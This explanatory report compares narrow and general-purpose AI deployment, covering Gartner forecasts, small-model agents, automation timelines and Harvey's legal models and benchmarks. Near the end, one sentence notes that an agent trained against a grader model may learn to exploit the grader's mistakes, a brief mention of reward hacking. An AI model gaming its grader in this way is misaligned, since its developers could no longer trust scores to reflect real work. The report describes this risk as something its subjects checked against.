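# Narrow AI or General-Purpose AI: Which Will Drive Deployment in the Next Decade

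## What narrow, general, tool and agent mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is used today in weather forecasting, driverless taxis, legal software, and chatbots that answer questions on almost any subject. Some of these systems can do only one job. Others run on a general model, which has learned from broad data and which people can use for many tasks without retraining it. The best known general models are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Forecasters disagree about which kind of system will account for most deployment, meaning AI in actual use, over the next ten years. Some expect businesses to adopt many systems, each made for a particular task, while others expect a few general models to do most of the work, including work that specialized systems do now.

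Both camps talk about "narrow" or "specialised" AI, but they do not always mean the same thing by it. *The myth of the monolith* (Kerry and Mishra, 2025) gives a common definition, in which narrow AI is "purpose-built for a defined set of tasks", while general-purpose AI learns from broad datasets and produces flexible outputs. Its examples of more specialised AI include three quite different things. GraphCast is a weather model that Google DeepMind trained only on weather data. QwenCoder is a programming model that Alibaba made by training a general model further on computer code. HealthScribe is a product Amazon sells for writing clinical notes, and a hospital can buy it without knowing what sort of model it uses.

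Sources classify even the standard examples differently. Kerry and Mishra use AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as their model case of narrow AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the later AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose AI because researchers can adapt such models to related tasks, like predicting how proteins interact or where small molecules bind to them.

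### Narrow in training, in ability or as a product

Much of this confusion goes away once we specify whether "narrow" describes a system's training (the data and the purpose for which the developer built it), its ability (the range of tasks the finished system can do), or the product (the job for which a company sells it).

A weather model such as GraphCast is narrow in all three respects. It learned from past weather, it can produce only a forecast, and nobody buys it for anything else. GraphCast and chess engines are purpose-built systems, meaning that their makers designed and trained them from the start for one task.

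A specialised product is software that a company sells for one kind of work, whatever sort of model runs inside it. For example, the legal AI firm Harvey sells law firms an assistant for reviewing contracts. If such an assistant passes each request to a general model, it is narrow only as a product, because its menus, price and customers are specific to law but the model could also plan a holiday or correct a school essay.

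The chatbot ChatGPT, for example, is general in both its training and its abilities, and OpenAI offers it to anyone for almost any purpose.

Under the definition in the EU's AI Act, as the European Commission quotes it, a model is general-purpose if it is competent at many different kinds of task, however its developer sells or releases it. The model inside the legal assistant is therefore still general-purpose in law, even though the product is narrow. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set a threshold of 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) for the training of a general-purpose model. But a model above that threshold does not count if it can only forecast the weather or transcribe speech, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). The law firm Freshfields notes that a smaller model may also count as general-purpose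 if it is competent at a broad enough range of tasks.

A forecast can depend on which sense of "narrow" and "general" the forecaster uses. If a thousand companies each sell an assistant for one trade, and all the assistants run on the same three general models, then there are a thousand specialised products but only three models, all of them general. A forecast that AI will become "more specialised" therefore means little unless the forecaster says whether it refers to products or models.

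### Pretraining, post-training and open weights

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and training is the process that sets them. In pretraining, a developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task. Few organisations can afford pretraining, so an organisation that wants a model for its own field usually starts from somebody else's.

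Post-training is further training of an existing model, using examples or rewards, to change how it does particular tasks. A developer using examples might train a general model on a large collection of radiological images. A developer using rewards lets the model attempt a task and then scores the attempt, based on either people's judgment or an automatic check of whether a sum is right or a program runs. The large AI companies put all their general models through post-training, so post-training alone does not make a model specialised. A specialised model, strictly speaking, is a general model that someone has trained further on data from one field, firm or task. This can be cheap. Some researchers have produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 training examples, taken from the output of a stronger model. But anyone who sells a specialised model faces competition from the developers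 of general models, who can use the same methods on the same tasks and whose next general model may already have the skill.

Whether an outsider can do any of this depends on access to the weights. Some developers keep the weights private and let customers use the model only over the internet. Others publish them, and anyone with suitable hardware can run and further train these open-weight models. A bank or a hospital can do so on its own machines, without sending its records to another company. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot recall them, and users can remove safeguards more easily. Open-weight models are also usually somewhat less capable than the leading closed models. In November 2025 an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put them less than a year behind. The leading closed models are the frontier models, meaning the most capable general models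 at a given date.

### Tools and agents

How much a system can do is separate from how much it does by itself. A tool gives an output and leaves the choice and the action to a person, while an agent takes a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) contrasts a financial adviser program that can only recommend trades with one that can carry out transactions worth millions of dollars on its own.

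Both programs could run on the same model. A general model becomes an agent largely through the software around it, which gives it a memory, a web browser or access to other programs, and lets it continue to the next step without waiting for a person. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) traces an agent's autonomy to "how the system is configured" and gives the example of Claude Code, a programming agent that users can set up to complete many steps from a single instruction. A more capable model can act more independently, but only if someone decides to allow it.

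There is no agreed definition of an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found that even the leading companies stress different things. OpenAI emphasizes accomplishing tasks independently for the user, while Anthropic emphasizes the model's control over how it does the task. The boundary between tools and agents isn't sharp either. *From Prompts to Context* (2026) places a "partner" between the two, a system that helps shape the task while a person still guides it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents in use, includes only systems that can do most tasks independently, even if they still turn to a person for critical decisions.

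Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score autonomy and generality on separate scales from 0 to 5. They give a Waymo driverless taxi 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality. ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot without access to other programs, gets 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assigned these scores by judgement, not measurement, but the pattern is hard to dispute, because the taxi does far fewer kinds of task than the chatbot and needs far less help. Combining the two distinctions gives four categories.

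| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A weather model: it produces a forecast, and a person decides whether to cancel the flight | A driverless taxi: it steers, brakes and chooses its route by itself |
| **General** | A chatbot that only answers questions | A general model with a browser and other programs, which works through a long task on a computer |

The taxi shows how real systems can be hard to categorize. It is narrow in ability and as a product, because it can only drive and passengers hire it only for that, but part of its training draws on a general model. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a component for rare and confusing scenes, which the company trained using Gemini, Google's general model, and then fine-tuned on driving data. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, this component can prompt the car to turn around even if the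 lane beside the fire is physically clear.

Its independence also has limits, some set by regulators rather than engineers. Waymo's driverless service had reached 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Two months later, California barred the cars from its freeways after they entered road-work zones, and Waymo paused freeway rides in every market, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026).

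### Augmentation and synergy

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes augmentation, in which a person with AI does better than the person alone, from synergy, in which the two together do better than either alone.

In an invented example, an insurance clerk checks 100 claims for fraud and judges 70 correctly. An AI system judges 85 of the same claims correctly. The clerk then works with the system's answers on the screen and gets 80 right. This is augmentation, because the clerk did better than the 70 achieved alone, but it is not synergy, because the clerk overruled the system in some cases where it was right and so fell short of its 85. If the two together had reached 90, there would have been both augmentation and synergy.

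Synergy is thus a harder test than augmentation whenever the AI alone is better than the person alone. If the person is better, the two tests are the same. Progress in AI can therefore increase augmentation while eliminating synergy. Suppose a new version of the system gets 95 claims right alone, and the clerk who uses it gets 92. The clerk gets 22 more claims right than without the AI, but the insurer would get three more right by using the AI alone.

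An insurer might keep the clerk anyway. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that augmentation is a sensible measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. But an experiment that only compares people with and without AI cannot show whether the people were adding anything, and the great majority of experiments make only that comparison. *AutoAnalysis*, a review that AI agents keep up to date (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found 1,955 comparisons between people working with AI and people working alone in 420 papers on generative AI. Only 171 of them also included a measurement of the AI by itself.

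### The questions in dispute

These terms reduce the disagreement about the next decade to three questions, which are more independent than the public argument suggests. For example, a few general models could handle most of the work and still leave every decision to people, while a purpose-built system can remove the person altogether, as driverless taxis do.

1. Will most deployment run on general models, or on specialised models and purpose-built systems? The answer may differ according to whether one counts users, volume of use, spending or tasks done.
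2. Is AI best understood as a tool that people use, or will agents do a large share of the work without approval of each step?
3. Does a person with AI do better than either alone, and does that advantage last as the AI improves?

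## Forecasts that specialised models will take over business use

The technology research firm Gartner (2025) predicted in April that by 2027 organisations would use small, task-specific models at least three times as much as general-purpose large language models (LLMs), which work mainly with text. In July, Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2027 more than half of the generative models (models that produce text, images, code and so on) used by enterprises would be specific to an industry or business function, up from 1% in 2024. It also estimated that customers would spend $14.2 billion on generative models in 2025, but only $1.1 billion of that, about 8%, on specialised ones.

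Gartner based its April forecast on the reasoning that general models become less accurate on tasks that need knowledge of a particular business, while smaller models answer faster and need less computing power. It named two ways to make a specialised model: further training on the company's data, and retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant company documents and adds them to each request. But retrieval does not change the model's weights, so a general model given a bank's lending manual is still a general model. If such set-ups count as specialised, the forecast could come true partly through general models.

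### Counting models, requests and dollars

The three figures can all be true of the same company. Suppose an insurer runs ten models. Nine are small, each trained further for one job such as sorting claims by type, and each handles 100,000 requests a month at a tenth of a cent per request. The tenth is a general model that staff use for everything else. It handles 300,000 requests a month at three cents each.

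| | Specialised | General | Specialised share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Requests per month | 900,000 | 300,000 | 75% |
| Spending per month | $900 | $9,000 | 9% |

This invented insurer meets both of Gartner's forecasts and still spends more than nine-tenths of its model budget on the general model. Which type of model is used more also depends on the unit of measurement, and Gartner's announcement did not define "usage volume". Sorting a claim might involve a page of text, while a request to a programming agent can involve hundreds of pages. If the general model's average request is 20 times as long as a small model's, the general model processes about 87% of the insurer's text.

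Spending figures are therefore not enough to refute the usage forecast, because the cost per use can differ between the two kinds of model. In Gartner's latest figures, for 2026, customers spend about 4.8 times as much on general models as on specialised ones. Specialised models would still be used three times as often if a general model cost about 14 times as much per use (3 × 4.8). Spending figures also leave out some use, because a company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines may pay nothing for the model. Gartner similarly said in 2025 that the impact of specialised models exceeds the direct spending on them.

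### Gartner's revisions

Gartner has given different dates for its forecast that over half of enterprise models will be specialised. In October, Gartner (2025) gave 2028 instead of 2027. Gartner's *3 Bold and Actionable Predictions for the Future of GenAI* (2025), a page dated December 5, still gave 2027, and it dated the starting share of about 1% to 2023 instead of 2024. A year's delay is small for a forecast of a fiftyfold rise in share, but anyone who wants to check the forecast's accuracy will have to choose a version.

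The spending estimates have moved in favour of specialised models. In July, Gartner (2026) published a forecast for 2026 and restated its figures for 2025. The table below compares these with the estimates of a year earlier. "Foundation models" is Gartner's term for general models.

| Year of spending | Date of estimate | Foundation models | Specialised models | Specialised share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
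| 2024 | July 2025 | $5.4bn | $0.3bn | 5% |
| 2025 | July 2025 | $13.1bn | $1.1bn | 8% |
| 2025 | July 2026 | $11.4bn | $1.6bn | 12% |
| 2026 | July 2026 | $23.4bn | $4.9bn | 17% |

Spending on specialised models is growing about twice as fast as spending on general models, at 210% in 2026 against 104%. The gap in dollars is still widening, because general spending is rising by $11.9 billion in 2026 and specialised spending by $3.3 billion. If both growth rates held, specialised spending would overtake general spending in about 2030, but total spending on models would by then have to be about 30 times its 2026 level. Growth rates usually fall well before that. Gartner itself forecasts a shift towards specialised models, but Arunasree Cheparthi, the Gartner analyst responsible for these estimates, said in 2025 that general models would remain the largest area of spending in the coming years.

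Spending on models of both kinds has grown faster than expected. In January, Gartner (2026) forecast spending on AI models of $26.4 billion in 2026 and $43.4 billion in 2027. This category seems slightly wider than the generative models in the table. By May, Gartner (2026) had raised the forecasts to $32.6 billion and $59.2 billion. The new 2026 figure is a little over 1% of the $2.6 trillion that Gartner forecast in May for all AI spending that year. More than half of that total was for infrastructure such as servers and chips, which can run either kind of model. By September, Gartner had raised the total to $2.7 trillion, according to *AI spend soars to unprecedented levels* (Gibson, 2026).

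Gartner has also dropped domain-specific language models from its annual list of ten strategic trends. They were on the October 2025 list but not the one for 2027, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Gartner发布2027十大技术趋势* (2026) gives in full. The first three entries on the new list are for kinds of data other than text: large quantitative models for numerical work, speech models that reason directly on audio, and "world models" that simulate physical surroundings. Gibson (2026), in *These are Gartner's top strategic technology trends for 2027*, reports the argument for quantitative models, which is that language models handle numbers by probabilistic guessing and so risk making errors and breaking regulations. Gartner expects quantitative models to replace language models in 25% of forecasting and modelling tasks by 2030, according to 陶 (2026), in *三道菜”看懂2027*. The list is supposed to change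 every year, so the omission isn't a retraction. But the new forecast is narrower, because it doesn't predict replacement in the other three-quarters of those tasks. Gartner's analyst Gao Ting recommends a mixed arrangement in which a language model interprets the problem and divides it up, a quantitative model does the calculation, and conventional software checks the important results.

### AI outside the market for generative models

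Gartner's two forecasts for specialised models concern business use, mostly of language models. They largely leave out purpose-built systems, some of which operate on a very large scale. A rough comparison is possible for 2025, the last full year.

OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT each week, and its revenue for the year was about $13 billion. That is more than Gartner's restated figure for worldwide spending on foundation models in 2025, presumably because much of OpenAI's income comes from subscriptions to a finished product. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, earned nearly $200 billion from advertising in the same year. More than 3.5 billion people opened one of its apps on an average day, and purpose-built ranking systems chose the posts and advertisements they saw. Waymo's driverless taxis gave about 14 million rides that year.

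Purpose-built AI was therefore ahead in 2025 by both the number of people a system affects and the revenue of the business that depends on it. Neither measure is quite fair. The revenue figure includes what advertisers pay Meta for people's attention, which the ranking system only makes more valuable. The number of people affected includes Meta's users, most of whom never asked an AI for anything, while ChatGPT's users did. It also gives little weight to the taxis, which carry far fewer people than Meta or ChatGPT reaches but replace all of a driver's work on each trip. Few chatbot answers fully replace anyone's work. A forecaster who says that "most AI" will be narrow can be right today simply by including advertising, but that would not help a law firm or a hospital decide what to buy.

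### The case for specialised systems

In 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4, *Does One Large Model Rule Them All?* by Raghu, Zaharia and Schmidt predicted that specialised systems would handle the most valuable work and general models the rest. The essay gives more of its reasoning than Gartner does. It asks the reader to imagine every task suitable for AI, ranked by value. At the top are a few tasks with large markets and clear requirements, and below them is a long tail of varied, less valuable jobs that nobody has specified very well.

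Their main reason is that every improvement in quality matters in valuable work. They imagine a much later GPT model that is useful for driving. A car company could not replace its whole system at once, so it would add the model as one component. Engineers would find driving-specific mistakes in testing and fix them with driving-specific solutions, until they had replaced the general component or surrounded it with specialised ones. Waymo has since taken some of these steps with its Gemini-based component for rare scenes.

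Raghu and colleagues add that learning from users' corrections requires close control over the system, which is hard to get with somebody else's general model. They also expect owners of valuable data to be reluctant to give it away. For example, they think the chip manufacturer TSMC would build its knowledge into AI itself, as would a top hedge fund with its trading methods. Zaharia's company, Databricks, sells tools for building custom models, so it stood to gain if this forecast came true.

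The essay's forecast for general models is less certain. If costs stayed at their 2023 level, or rose tenfold with little extra benefit, cheaper copies would catch up and general models would become a commodity. A few very expensive general models would keep their position only if usefulness rose in proportion to cost, and even then they would mainly serve the long tail.

This forecast is hard to test because "systems" could mean products or models, so a legal assistant that runs on Claude could count as a success for it. The essay has done well if it meant products, but its forecast is more doubtful if it meant models, because its examples of high-value work included coding assistants, and the coding assistant Claude Code runs on a general model.

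### Small models inside agents

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from researchers at the chip company Nvidia, proposes that agents should use small models by default and call a large one only when a step needs general reasoning or open conversation. It defines a small model as one that fits on an ordinary consumer device and answers fast enough to serve one user's agent. In 2025 this meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

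The argument rests on how agents break a job into steps. Many of these steps are repetitive, such as recognising what the user wants, extracting a date from a document, or writing a command in the exact format that another program requires. A general model's wider abilities give it no advantage in these steps, and its flexibility can hurt if it occasionally answers in the wrong format. A small model that has learned only one format is less likely to make that mistake.

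Small models have also improved. Among the paper's examples, Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched 30-billion-parameter models on tests of common-sense reasoning and programming while running about 15 times as fast. A Salesforce model with 8 billion parameters beat GPT-4o at calling other programs. Running a 7-billion-parameter model reduces delay, energy use and computation by a factor of 10 to 30 compared with a model of 70 to 175 billion. The 14-fold gap required by Gartner's usage forecast falls within this range, although customer prices can differ a lot from computing costs.

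The paper also describes how a company could make the change:

1. Record the requests that the agent sends to its large model, and the answers.
2. Remove private information, and collect 10,000 to 100,000 examples.
3. Group the requests to find the tasks that recur.
4. Choose a small model for each task and train it further on those examples, sometimes by having it imitate the large model.
5. Send those tasks to the small models, and repeat as usage changes.

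The large model therefore produces the training data for the models that replace it. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey published a few months later, recommends the same division of labour and reserves large models for tasks such as long chains of reasoning and safety-critical judgements.

One objection the Nvidia researchers considered is that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation, however narrow the task. They reply that further training can make the small model as reliable as a task requires, and that an agent can break difficult problems into steps simple enough for it. Breaking up a problem works if somebody can specify the steps in advance. It is less convincing for work in which deciding on the next step is the hard part, and the comparisons with older or larger models don't settle whether small models can do that work. Companies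 may also give agents harder jobs as AI improves, in which case small models could keep becoming good enough for earlier jobs while companies use large models for the new ones.

Another objection concerns cost, and the researchers concede that it remains unresolved. A provider can keep a general model in use all day by serving thousands of customers, while a company's own specialised model may sit idle much of the time, and the company has to pay staff to maintain it. The researchers also accept that the industry's existing investment in large models could keep those models dominant, and they give no date for the shift to specialised ones.

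A small model can still be general-purpose. If developers of general models sell cheap, small versions that are good enough for the repetitive steps, most of the savings in the Nvidia paper will be available without anyone training a specialised model.

The paper and the 2023 essay both favour specialised models but disagree about where general models belong. Raghu and colleagues cite sorting customer-support requests as low-value work that suits a general model. The Nvidia researchers consider recognising a user's intent, a similar task, a typical job for a small specialised model. The better choice probably depends on volume. A company that sorts a hundred requests a week will not recover the cost of training its own model, but one that sorts a million might do so quickly.

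### What companies did in 2026

The 2026 evidence on usage comes mostly from individual companies and partly supports each side. Marshall (2026) reports in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* that Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, uses small tuned models for repeated, well-defined jobs, such as matching freelancers to clients' projects, and larger models for open-ended work. This is close to what the Nvidia paper recommends. Adobe's marketing agent uses a cheaper model to select the relevant background, then passes the request to a larger model.

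PayPal moved its shopping agent to a smaller, faster model and trained it further. Accuracy improved, but not enough. The company later decided to do less of this training, partly because it has to repeat the work whenever it changes the underlying model. It now combines some tuned models with others that it uses without further training.

Marshall also gives figures on how hard it is to change models. In October 2026 the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees, and 47% said that their company had replaced the model in a working AI system during the past year while keeping the rest of the application. Of these:

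- 70% needed at least a few weeks of engineering work beyond changing the model itself, and 36% needed more than a month.
- 13% found that it took almost no effort.
- 55% found that the new model did as well as the old one or better. The other 45% had to rework the application after performance fell, or went back to the original model.

Engineers write instructions, tests and connections to other programs to suit the way one model behaves, and a new model can behave differently even if it is more capable. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the file-storage company Box, told VentureBeat that this surrounding software now affects results more than the choice among frontier models.

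The survey weakens a common argument for general models, that each new release replaces existing specialised models, because a company whose tuned model works has reason to keep it for a while. But the same reluctance to switch favours a general model already in use over a small specialised one, and the Nvidia researchers' plan usually starts with a working application built around a large model. Almost half of the respondents' companies did make a change within a year, so this reluctance seems to delay replacement more than prevent it. The survey did not cover whether the replacements were general or specialised.

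### Forecasts of general automation

Some forecasters expect general systems to become so capable that the trade-offs above will matter much less. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published new estimates for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on November 10, 2026. They all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, roughly, an AI company would do better with only automated researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work.

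Lifland and colleagues' largest single piece of evidence is an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR thought that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI made progress 1.7 times as fast. They then extrapolate several trends, including researchers' reports of how much AI helps them, and most of the simple methods give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

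These estimates are serious, but their basis is weak. METR would not have been surprised if overall progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and the lower end would imply a much weaker effect. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November was under 4% in the group's own model, even on its most aggressive settings, and the group has no firm explanation of why the model was wrong. Its forecasts have also changed unevenly. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of programming at a leading AI company from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change.

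Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who expects slower progress, debated Kokotajlo later in November. Patel (2026) summarises the debate in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly accelerates its own development, will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, a few years beyond the coming decade, but a median that close leaves a substantial chance that it will happen within the decade.

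A larger panel forecasts slower progress still. The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, about a system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and experts put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier. Multiplying the experts' 80% and 25% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039.

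The panel answered in April and May 2026, and its short-term forecasts already look too cautious. Experts expected that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on May 8, three days before the survey closed. This also casts doubt on the panel's later dates, though underestimating one year's progress on software tasks is weak evidence about every office job in 2050.

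These are all forecasts of what AI will be able to do, not of how widely it will be deployed. The panel's definition allows a system to cost up to five times as much as the human labour it replaces, and few employers would want it at that price. Adoption can also trail ability by many years, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, a general system would be able to do the work that most specialised models do today, but a specialised model might well still be cheaper. An automated AI researcher could also train small models for a company at a fraction of what human engineers cost. General capability might then reach users largely as a collection of narrower services, as the engineer Eric Drexler forecast.

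## Legal work: a specialised model overtaken and rebuilt

The legal AI company Harvey has tried both approaches that these forecasts compare. It built a specialised model with OpenAI in 2024, relied on general models from several developers in 2025, and went back to training its own in 2026. Law is the kind of valuable, exacting work in which Raghu and colleagues expected specialised systems to win. By September 2026 Harvey had more than 3,000 customers and over $400 million in annual recurring revenue, according to *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (Ambrogi, 2026).

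### The case-law model of 2024

Harvey wanted lawyers to paste in a client's question and get a thorough answer that cited its sources. It first tried fine-tuning and retrieval, the two methods Gartner later named for making a specialised model, but neither worked well enough. Harvey's co-founder Winston Weinberg explains in OpenAI's *Harvey* that retrieval could answer simple questions about areas of law that a lawyer didn't know well. Case-law research is harder because the lawyer is looking for support for a particular argument.

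Harvey and OpenAI therefore put the knowledge into the model itself. They started with Delaware case law and then added the rest of the United States, for the equivalent of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Harvey then showed the custom model's answers beside GPT-4's to lawyers at ten of the largest law firms. The lawyers preferred the custom model 97% of the time, usually because its answer was longer and more complete and covered more of the relevant cases.

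With a margin that wide, the custom model was clearly better than GPT-4 at this job. But custom training may not have been the only way to achieve that result. The comparison was apparently with GPT-4 alone, without a search of case law, and people often favour longer answers regardless of quality.

In August 2024 Harvey published a broader test. *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024) describes tasks, such as drafting a board resolution or finding contradictions among trial exhibits, based on the time entries lawyers use to bill clients. Each task has a rubric, a list of criteria for marking the answer. An answer earns points for what it should contain and loses points for faults such as invented facts. Its score is the net total divided by the points available. If 20 points are available, an answer that earns 16 and loses 2 for an invented citation scores 70%.

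Harvey's own system scored 74% on BigLaw Bench, ahead of every general model tested. Case-law research, the custom model's main job, made up only 8.5% of the litigation tasks, so the benchmark is a weak measure of that work and a better one of what a law firm would want from an assistant overall.

### Overtaken within a year

Later in 2024 OpenAI released o1, a general model that reasons at length before it answers, and Harvey found that it beat existing general models on legal tests without further training. Harvey (2025) reported that by May 2025, less than nine months after the first BigLaw Bench results, seven models outperformed the original Harvey system. Three of the seven came from developers other than OpenAI.

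Harvey had put each of these models inside its own software and adjusted the software to suit it, so the comparison was not between general models on their own and a specialised one. Harvey no longer had to teach a model the basics of legal reasoning, and its software could concentrate on how the model carried out tasks and used a firm's documents. It added models from Anthropic and Google and began sending each request to whichever model suited it best. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was very good at drafting but weak at trial preparation, because it handled rules of evidence such as hearsay poorly. Asplund (2025), in *Harvey at $150M ARR*, writes that general reasoning models forced Harvey to scrap its fine-tuned legal model.

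Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that general models improved from about 60% in the GPT-4o period to about 90% by February 2026, well above the 74% that had once been the best score. Harvey's other co-founder, the AI researcher Gabe Pereyra, had warned of something like this in 2024, when he advised founders to build for future models so that a new release would not solve their problem as a side effect.

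Losing the specialised model did not visibly harm Harvey. Asplund estimates that the company's recurring revenue rose from $50 million a year at the end of 2024 to $150 million in November 2025, and it has more than doubled since. Customers were buying a specialised product that ran on general models for most of this period, so Harvey's growth was a success for specialised products but not for specialised models.

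### A harder test

A test on which most models score about 90% does little to distinguish them. In May 2026 Harvey released the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), with 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of practice. *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes how LAB imitates the way a partner delegates work to a junior lawyer. The agent receives an instruction of about 50 words and a folder of client documents, only some of them relevant, and must produce a finished piece of work.

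One task concerns the purchase of a fictional software company for $458 million. The agent must find every clause that a change of ownership would trigger, assess the risk to the deal, and write a memo for the board. The folder contains eight important contracts and other papers that may be irrelevant. The rubric's 57 criteria cover nine legal issues and range from noticing that one licence would stop being exclusive to adding up the client's total financial exposure.

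LAB's main score is also much stricter than BigLaw Bench's. Under its "all-pass" rule, a task counts as passed only if the work meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report which finds eight of ten risks isn't 80% useful, because either of the missing two could change the deal's price or surface after it closes.

The rule turns small error rates into large failure rates. If a task has 50 criteria and an agent meets each one independently with probability *p*, it passes the task with probability *p*⁵⁰.

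| Criteria met | Tasks passed, with 50 independent criteria |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 97% | 22% |
| 99% | 61% |

An agent that improves from 97% to 99% therefore passes almost three times as many tasks. In practice the criteria aren't independent, since misreading one contract can cause several failures at once. Failures are then concentrated in fewer tasks, so the pass rate is higher than the formula predicts. *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 met 93.6% of criteria on the firm's version of the benchmark in July. The model passed 14.2% of tasks, compared with the formula's prediction of about 4%.

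Harvey (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.7% on one of its tests, BigLaw Bench, and 2.5% on the other, LAB. The tests differ in both tasks and scoring, but much of the gap reflects two uses of AI. A draft that is nine-tenths right greatly helps a lawyer who will check and finish it anyway. For a firm that wants to send out an agent's work without correcting it, the all-pass score on LAB is the relevant measure. A junior lawyer's first draft would presumably fail many of LAB's tasks too.

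*Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 led with 7.1% of tasks passed. GPT-5.5 passed 2.1%, though it was the best model in some practice areas. Opus 4.7 was expensive, at about $50.90 per task, and took about 22 minutes on each. Two days after these results, its successor, Opus 4.8, became the first model above 10%, with 10.4% (Harvey, 2026). Opus 5 reached 11.7% in July (Harvey, 2026).

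### A cheap worker with an expensive adviser

These prices gave Harvey a reason to look at specialised models again. In June its partner Fireworks, which trains and runs open-weight models for customers, compared several arrangements on 100 LAB tasks. Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.1 are open-weight general models from Chinese developers.

| System | Tasks passed (of 100) | Total cost | Cost per task passed |
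|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | $954 | $68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | $560 | $51 |
| GLM 5.1 | 12 | $121 | $10 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11 | $75 | $7 |
| Kimi K2.6 with further training | 15 | $84 | $6 |
| GLM 5.1, consulting Opus 4.7 | 18 | $368 | $20 |

For the further training, Fireworks ran Kimi K2.6 on LAB tasks, kept the attempts that satisfied the rubrics, and trained the model to imitate them. The process required no human relabelling.

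The last arrangement needed no training. GLM 5.1, the "worker", did the reading and drafting and could call Opus, the "adviser", just as it could call a search program. It chose when to call Opus, usually while checking a draft, and did so an average of 0.83 times per task. After an answer, it resumed the task and took more steps than it would have alone. This is close to the Nvidia researchers' proposal that agents should call a large model only when they need one, except that the worker here was itself a general model.

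The differences in quality are too small to rank these systems with confidence. With 100 tasks, chance alone could easily produce a gap of four between two equally good systems. The differences in cost are far too large to be due to chance, but most of the saving came from replacing an expensive general model with a cheap one rather than from specialisation. Without specialised training, Kimi K2.6 already cost less than a tenth as much as Opus and passed only three fewer tasks.

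Opus 4.7 passed 14% of tasks here, at $9.54 per task, but only 7.1% in Harvey's own test, at more than five times that price. The tasks and the software around the model evidently affect the results greatly, so scores from separate versions of LAB are not directly comparable.

### Reinforcement learning against expert rubrics

Reinforcement learning, or post-training with rewards, works most easily where a computer can check the result. Legal memos have no such check, but LAB's rubrics offer a substitute by breaking an expert's judgement into dozens of yes-or-no questions that another model can answer.

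The model that grades the agent's work must be reliable, or the agent may learn to exploit its mistakes. Before training GLM-5.1 this way, Harvey and Applied Compute compared the verdicts of possible graders with those on which GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 agreed. Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* reports that the much cheaper GPT-5 Mini matched more than 97% of these shared verdicts. Training then raised the share of criteria that GLM-5.1 met from 85.3% to 91.3%, and the share of tasks it passed from 5.9% to 12.6%.

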